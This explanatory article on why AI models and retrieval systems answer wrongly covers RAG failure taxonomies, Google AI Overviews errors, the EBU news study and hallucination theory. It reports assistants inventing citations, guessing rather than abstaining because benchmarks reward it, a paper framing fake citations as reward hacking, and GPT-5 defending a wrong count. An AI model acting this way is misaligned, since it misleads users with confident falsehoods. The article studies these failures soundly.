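Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) published one of the early lists of such errors in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They had built three systems: one for reviewing research papers, one for students' questions about a course, and one that put 1,000 biomedical questions to GPT-4. The first three failures are content missing from the collection, a right document ranked too low, and a right document dropped before it reaches the model. In the fourth, the answer is in the input but the model doesn't extract it, typically because the text contains noise or contradictions. The other three are a wrong format, the wrong level of detail, and an incomplete answer. The list doesn't include citation errors, and the paper doesn't include counts of how often each failure occurred.

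Later classifications deal with systems that search several times before they answer. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates a retriever error, where a sensible search misses the evidence, from a search error, where the model searched for the wrong person or made an unsupported assumption. Without that distinction, an engineer could spend weeks improving an index that did not cause the failure. *Doctor-RAG* assigns each failure to the earliest component that made it unrecoverable, and limits the repair to that component. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, add a set of wrong answers labelled by type and an automatic way to label new ones.

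*FAIR-RAG* (2025) traced the errors of a single system and found that failed retrieval caused 32.5% of them. In another 31.0%, the model received the right evidence and still answered wrongly. The remaining 36.5% came from the system's own decision steps, such as judging whether it had enough evidence. Retrieval caused 47% of errors on trivia questions, while reasoning caused a larger share of errors on questions that required several linked facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, attributes 40.9% of failures to retrieval and 30.9% to generation. These pooled figures can only be a rough guide because the systems differ so much.

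These figures are shares of errors, so they are easy to misread. Suppose 33 of 100 errors come from retrieval and 31 from the model. If repairing retrieval corrects all 33 answers, the model's share of the remaining errors rises from 31% to 46%, although it makes no more mistakes than before. The number of errors per 1,000 questions is a better measure of whether a repair worked.

### Rocks, glue and Google's AI Overviews

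AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. Soon after Google announced them for everyone in the United States in May 2024, people shared examples of absurd advice, including eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google says the summaries generally don't make things up and attributes the errors to misread queries, misread web pages and a shortage of good information.

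"How many rocks should I eat?" is what Google calls a data void. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and hardly any serious page addressed it. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website. The search found that article, the model reproduced it accurately, and the link led to the right page. The article was also sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, since a plausible answer followed from it. Of the six questions, the answer failed only the first, because the collection being searched, the web, had no reliable answer. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

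Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and forum posts. All of these control which pages the model receives or when a summary appears. Google also says that AI Overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the queries where they appeared. That figure counts harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't measure how often the answers are wrong.

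Two years later, the company Oumi ran an outside test of AI Overviews for the New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview contained the right answer, and its own model to check whether the cited text supported every claim. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, about 91% had the right answer. 39% were both right and fully supported, and 52% were right but contained at least one unsupported claim.

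Oumi called a claim "unsupported" if the passages that the links highlighted didn't support it, but the model may have used other parts of those pages, or pages it didn't cite. So some of these claims are probably true and came from a document the reader can't identify. That is still a citation error, but not necessarily a hallucination. Oumi also sells tools for building such checkers, so it has an interest in the result. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. The second objection is fair, because The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had failed.

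Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025 and early 2026 on 158 questions that it could assess both times. Right answers rose from 89% to 94%, while right answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. All these figures are shares of the 158 overviews, although The Decoder reports the second pair as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

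The New York Times also found errors in overviews that had the right page among their sources. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Another gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Better ranking might have prevented the museum error, but it couldn't have prevented the one about Yo-Yo Ma.

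### How assistants handled the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran one of the largest studies of AI assistants' answers about the news, published as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. Most of the attention went to the finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

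This figure is the share of answers with a serious problem in at least one of the five areas the journalists rated (accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising), not the share of false answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the linked page didn't support and answers with no links. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants (18–22%).

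Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. The wording of the test may explain part of Gemini's result. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other sites or to nothing. The EBU suggests that the request may have prompted this. If so, the error rate on ordinary questions could be lower.

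An outsider can partly infer why a system gave a wrong answer, as the answers to "Who is the Pope?" show. Broadcasters asked the question a few weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded Francis. When Finland's Yle asked it in Swedish, ChatGPT named Francis and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle as one of its sources, which suggests that the search returned the wrong document. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis, and also that he had died on 21 April 2025. Such a recent date very likely came from a retrieved page, so the model had probably received the fact it needed but failed to infer that Francis was no longer pope. Confirming either explanation would require checking the developers' logs.

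Some errors were subtler. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when its source said he lacked "preparation". Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

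The BBC had run an earlier round on its own, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a clear improvement. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. The companies have released newer models since then, so these percentages may not apply to today's assistants.

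### What code can repair

Code, settings and the choice of documents determine what reaches the model. Many of the problems at this stage can be fixed with ordinary engineering, though the fixes may have side effects.

| What failed | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is not in the collection | Add the page, or refresh the copies more often | Questions that no reliable page answers |
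| The right passage ranks too low | Add keyword search or a reranker | Questions with many combined conditions |
| Code cuts the passage off | Raise the limit, or send fewer passages | More distracting text, if the limit goes up |
| The passage lacks its surroundings | Keep tables whole and add the document's title | Facts spread over several documents |
| The model misreads or ignores the passage | Remove competing passages | The model's tendency to misread |
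| The citation doesn't fit | Reject links to pages that the search never returned | Real pages that don't support the claim |

Barnett and colleagues found that including the file name and passage number with each retrieved passage helped their course assistant extract the right information.

Code can check some parts of a citation. The EBU's journalists found links to pages that had never existed, and a program can catch these by comparing each link with the list of retrieved pages. It can also check quotations by comparing them, character by character, with the retrieved text. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes in the study, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and left the quotation marks in place. Checking a paraphrase, however, requires a judgement about meaning. A program that compares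 characters can't determine whether "experience" is a fair substitute for "preparation", and a second language model that checks the first will also make some mistakes.

Misreading is harder still to diagnose, because the document is right and the code has delivered it. To find the cause, the engineer can make a test copy of the equipment passage, change $10 to $13, and give the model only that copy. If the answer becomes $13, the model is reading the passage, and the other documents retrieved with it probably caused the error. If the model still answers "25 cents", the figure is coming from its weights, and no change to the index will remove it.

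## Why a model that runs correctly still states falsehoods

Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant for the birthday of Eastgate's architect. No page in the collection contains it, so the search correctly returns nothing useful. The system prompt instructs the model to say when the pages don't contain the answer, but the assistant replies "14 March". Tests have found no fault in the code, the instructions or the documents, so the date must have come from the model's weights.

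Real models also give false answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining makes a model produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training could remove this tendency, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

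### Producing answers and judging them

The argument applies only to plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. A valid text is a true statement or an abstention such as "I don't know". An error contains at least one falsehood, so partly right answers count as errors. This rule is crude but keeps the mathematics simple.

In a different, hypothetical task called "Is-It-Valid", a judge receives one text at a time and has to say whether it is valid. Half of the texts come from the training data, which is assumed to be all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge because it assigns every text a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge calls a text valid when its probability is above 1/|E|.

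The theorem connects the model's performance as a judge with its performance as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model produces is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model misjudges in the Is-It-Valid task.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
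- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it would accept and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

Suppose a town has 1,000 local authors, all equally likely to come up in conversation. Of the 365,000 possible statements about their birthdays, 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. The model's training text happened to include 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 authors, the text included only their names, so the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates.

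When used to judge statements, this model accepts the 800 it has learned and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements whose probability is just below the threshold. It misjudges 20% of the valid texts, but these make up only half of the task, so err_iiv is 10% and the formula has a factor of 2. The bound is 2 × 10% − 1,000/364,000 − 0, or 19.7%. When used to generate statements, the model produces one about the 200 unfamiliar authors a fifth of the time, and 364 out of 365 of those are false. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, slightly above the bound.

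The example depends on δ being zero, meaning the model produces statements about unfamiliar authors as often as people do. A model that only repeated the 800 birthdays it had learned would make no errors. But it would assign all its probability to statements that make up 80% of the distribution, so δ would be 20 points and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid errors in a similar way.

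Pretraining tends to drive δ towards zero. Suppose the texts that a model would accept make up 80% of the training text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising all of those probabilities by the same factor and lowering the rest would reduce the training penalty, so training isn't finished while such an adjustment still helps. A δ near zero is a weak kind of calibration, which even a model that gives every text the same probability would satisfy. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

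The theorem doesn't depend on the type of network. Besides missing knowledge, err_iiv can be high because the model is too simple for the task. A model that uses only the previous two words can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". It must give "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind", so on average across the two it will be wrong at least half the time.

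### Facts that appear once in training

Birthdays can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model can only learn the ones in its training data. Its error rate depends on how often it has to give a birthday that wasn't in that data. An estimator devised by Alan Turing can approximate this frequency without a list of the missing birthdays. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%.

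In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result. The newer version adds questions and abstentions, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

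N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of people whose birthday appears in exactly one of them, divided by N. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to one question, which is 364 for birthdays. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guarantee depends heavily on N:

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
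| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

So the round figure of 20% holds only for very large collections of text. For those, it is close to the best possible bound, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about s.

The result needs several other assumptions:

- The 20% is a share of mentions, although the paper's summary speaks of "birthday facts". Suppose a text covers 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 of them ten times each. Then 20% of the people appear once, but s is only 200/8,200, or 2.4%.
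- Questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. If the library's readers mostly ask about obscure architects, the error rate will be higher.
- The birthdays are random and unrelated to each other, and there is only one way to write each of them.
- The model is calibrated. If δ is 10 points, the guarantee falls from about 20% to about 10%.

Even a model with perfect memory would face the same bound, because its errors would all concern birthdays it had never seen. The bound uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many unseen birthdays there are.

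The capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, so s is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages and in other people's bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network may be a poor way to store such records. They may well be right, but if so, the bound for facts seen once doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

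Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They first used simple models that generate each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

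The researchers then damaged the calibration on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, a small network, it made roughly 40% fewer false statements. Its accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the change. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The theory doesn't predict this difference, since a lower bound only limits how good a model can be. The experiments also used invented biographies and networks that are tiny by today's standards. The two reviewers listed in the published paper, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently developed the theory.

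### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers can still train a model to abstain afterwards. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, says that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The second part of the argument is about why it hasn't.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining never scores better, however low p is. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers who pick the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

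A penalty changes this. If each wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
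| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Answer if confidence is above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

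OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google's AI Overviews. The older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and a small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and the newer model on 26%, because the newer model abstained on about half. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4, both below the 0 they would get by abstaining on every question.

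### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself. For example, the question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong birthday is usually harmless but a wrong load limit for a lift can be dangerous. A model tuned to a hidden penalty for one use will look too bold or too cautious in another, whereas a good model can adjust to a stated penalty and do well at every level.

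They tested this on their two small models. (The figures for ordinary SimpleQA differ a little from OpenAI's earlier ones because they ran the test again.)

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini, ordinary question** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess** | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| **o4-mini, ordinary question** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
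| **o4-mini, told to make its best guess** | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both models are told that wrong guesses carry no penalty. Its lower accuracy on ordinary questions understated its knowledge because it guessed less often.

The same figures show that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it couldn't answer. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which only about 6 (9%) were right. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43% were right. The two conditions were separate runs, so this comparison is approximate, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

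However, users rarely say how much an error would harm them, so Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions are closer to real use. An operator could state a threshold in the system prompt instead, but the library would then have to test whether its model follows it.

### Whether false answers are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions:

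| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | **A** | B | A |
| **Model 2** | C | **C** | A |
| **Model 3** | B | A | **B** |
| **Right answer** | anything but A | anything but C | anything but B |

The bottom row defines the right answer to each question as something other than the bold entry above it. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on through an infinite list. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model in the list, so more training doesn't help. If the right answer to question n must instead differ from the answers of all models from 1 to n, then model n is wrong on question n and every question after it, so it makes infinitely many errors.

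The proof is sound, but it defines the right answers as ones that differ from the models' outputs. It shows that every model fails on some imaginable set of right answers. It gives no reason to think that birthdays or closing times are such a set. Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n such strings, so for a large enough n any model with a realistic limit on its computing time will fail.

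One reply is that a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models. Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives outside knowledge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about usefulness, since the database program avoids hallucinating by answering very few questions, while the theorem concerns models that must answer at least some questions they have never seen.

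Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that errors may occur on infinitely many questions, but point out that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all questions have one word, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but only about one question in a million is that long, so a system that failed on all of them and no others would hardly ever fail in practice.

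The probability of an error can provably be made as small as one likes under three conditions: every answer in the training data is acceptable, the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and there is enough data. The proof uses a deliberately simple program that memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty text for new questions, which are rare when there is enough data.

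"Enough" can be an absurdly large amount. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion different texts of ten characters, and the question about Eastgate's closing time is more than four times that long. But this is the worst case, where the answers follow no pattern, and Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest that real models need so much. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, we should blame the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. This seems right, and it fits with the bound for facts seen once. For a fixed set of facts, that bound also shrinks as the training text grows, because fewer facts appear only once.

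### Criticism of the incentive explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring can't solve the problem because a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows. It must produce some next token, so it can't choose between answering and not answering. "I don't know" is just another pattern of words, and nothing inside the model can determine when those words are appropriate. As evidence they cite their "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

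The oracle is good evidence that an outside check can work where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that incentives can't work. Kalai and colleagues would expect their own database program to do equally well. The claim that models can't tell when to abstain is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini, whose volunteered answers were right nearly five times as often as its forced guesses. An abstention may be a learned pattern of words, but it still prevents errors if the right questions trigger it. Ackermann and Emanuilov also give little weight to the first half of the theory, that hallucinations originate in pretraining and not in scoring.

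*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for answering rather than abstaining, but never separate them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest answer differs between them.

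The experiments in *Nature* vary the instructions and the scoring but not the training. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare how often each gives a false answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that theoretical limits and imperfect data guarantee some errors, which scoring then makes more common. The two halves of the theory together imply nearly the same thing.

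Another criticism concerns the word "fact". *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework counts any statement the training distribution can produce as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it's true. The later papers define errors as falsehoods, which is closer to what people mean by a hallucination. But they also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, which is never true of real training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that false training text should only raise the error rate.

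### How often recent models are wrong

The *Nature* paper also includes a test of four large models in February 2026, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered first in the ordinary way and then with a consistency check. For the check, the model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The paper gives the share of correct answers and a net score (correct minus wrong), from which the other shares follow to within a point or two:

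| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These figures are a poor guide to how often the library's assistant would be wrong, because SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. They aren't a fair ranking either, because OpenAI's researchers ran three competitors' models with default settings and didn't try to equalise the cost. All four developers have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different.

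The results fit the incentive explanation fairly well. The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models', but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive, because there the check didn't abstain and only chose the better of the two answers.

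Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1 point, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. They may have kept guessing out of a habit learned in training, or because they are poor at judging what they know. The results fit both explanations.

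Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, although Anthropic's models compete on the same leaderboards as the others. Scoring alone evidently doesn't determine how cautious a model is, and developers can choose to accept lower accuracy. Some developers have also begun to report other measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

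The test can't confirm the first half of the theory, because the bound applies to calibrated models straight after pretraining, and these four have had a lot of further training. Checking the bound would require their pretrained versions and a count of how often each SimpleQA fact appears in the training text.

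## Errors that come from tokens and the transformer architecture

The link between false answers and facts seen once in training holds for any kind of network. Other errors seem to depend on how the network is built. An assistant may miscount the letters in a title, or fail at a question that combines two facts it gets right separately. More training can remove some of these errors, although people often call them architectural, which implies that it can't.

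The transformers behind most current models are stacks of layers, often several dozen. The main part of each layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the code uses learned weights to compute a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. The share that token i takes from token j is

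a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d), with the sum running over all tokens m up to and including i

where q is a query, k is a key and d is their length. The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, later tokens would be available during training, when the network is supposed to predict them. Another component in each layer then processes every token separately. Both components add their results to the numbers already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection.

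### Letters and digits inside tokens

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and passes the network a number for each one, so the network doesn't receive the letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts into "st", "raw" and "berry". (The paper misprints "st" as "str".) Nothing in the number for "berry" indicates that it contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned that the pieces contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, and must then add them up. It can learn these counts only from text that reveals spelling, such as dictionaries, crosswords and typing errors. GPT-4o often failed to count the r's correctly in a test of 7,790 English words.

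Tokens don't explain all of these failures. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, which on average counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but gave the position of its last occurrence correctly only 32% of the time. Success at counting had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05). It correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Models were worse at finding a letter's first occurrence when the letter was inside a long token (−0.23). All of these correlations are fairly weak.

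Newer models often count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, possibly because the question became famous and entered their training text. On 7 August 2025, Healy (2025) asked the newly released GPT-5 how many times "b" appears in "blueberry", and it defended a wrong count despite several objections. The blogger minimaxir (2025) then ran 274 trials and found that the chat version of GPT-5 was often wrong.

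*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models to count the letters in a word. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words of one token and 46.2% of words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, so this decline can't all be due to the tokenizer. Random strings of the same length are a better control, because tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English). Across all the tasks, 172 of 197 comparisons showed no clear difference between English and random strings. Random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25, so unfamiliar words are not the problem, and long tokens are a plausible explanation.

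Tokenization causes similar trouble with numbers. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 12345 into "123" and "45", and 6789 into "678" and "9". The last token contains tens and units in the first number but only units in the second, so a model can't add the numbers simply by lining up their tokens.

Some tokens cause errors because they hardly ever occur in the training text. This can happen when developers build the token list from a different sample of text than the one they train on, as they often do. Training barely adjusts the weights for such a token, so a question that contains it can produce repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated text (*GlitchMiner*, 2024). The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently a Reddit username. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found these tokens in a wide range of models by inspecting the tokenizer and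 the weights, then prompting the models with the suspected tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of them. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Facts that work in only one direction

If the only relevant sentence in the training text is "Lena Brandt designed the Eastgate branch", the model may be able to answer "What did Lena Brandt design?" but not "Who designed the Eastgate branch?"

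*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others always had the name first. When given a description and asked for the name, the largest version was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The model could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the failure was in recalling facts learned in training.

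The training procedure causes this error. When the model trains on "A is B", the penalty depends on how well it predicts B after A, so nothing trains it to predict A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap is wider than it looks. For popular facts, the training text often states the fact in both directions, which hides the problem. But most facts are rare, and Golovneva,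 Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that this is why the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

Researchers still reported this failure in 2026 after ordinary left-to-right training, but mostly in models they had trained for the purpose, so their results are a poor guide to how often a current assistant fails in this way. An engineer who suspects the failure can check by asking the question in the other direction.

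### Text in the middle of a long input

The assistant with the late laptop did worse when the right passage was ninth of ten than when it was alone. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, measured such effects with 2,655 questions. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed its position:

| What GPT-3.5-Turbo received | Correct answers |
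|---|---|
| Only the right document | 88.3% |
| 20 documents, right one first | 75.8% |
| 20 documents, right one tenth | 53.8% |
| 20 documents, right one last | 63.2% |
| No documents | 56.1% |

The model did slightly worse with the right document in the middle than with no documents at all. Some other models varied much less. Claude 1.3, for instance, scored between 56% and 60% in every position.

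Later work traces the U-shape to the causal mask. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that it is present before training starts. Take an input of four tokens and a network of two layers, with attention spread evenly over the tokens that the mask allows. All four tokens can draw on token 1, but only token 4 can draw on itself. So information from token 1 reaches the last position by many routes, including through tokens 2 and 3. The residual connection works in the other direction, because it preserves part of what the last token already contained. If each layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention, these are the shares that reach the last position:

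| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention alone** | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| **With residual connections** | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add the effect of positional encoding, which gives the network information about each token's position, and also get broad, often U-shaped curves. These theories describe a starting tendency that training can weaken, and Chowdhury doesn't claim it is insurmountable.

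Some newer models seem to have overcome this problem on easy tasks. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the document was in the input, even when the input was close to the model's maximum length.

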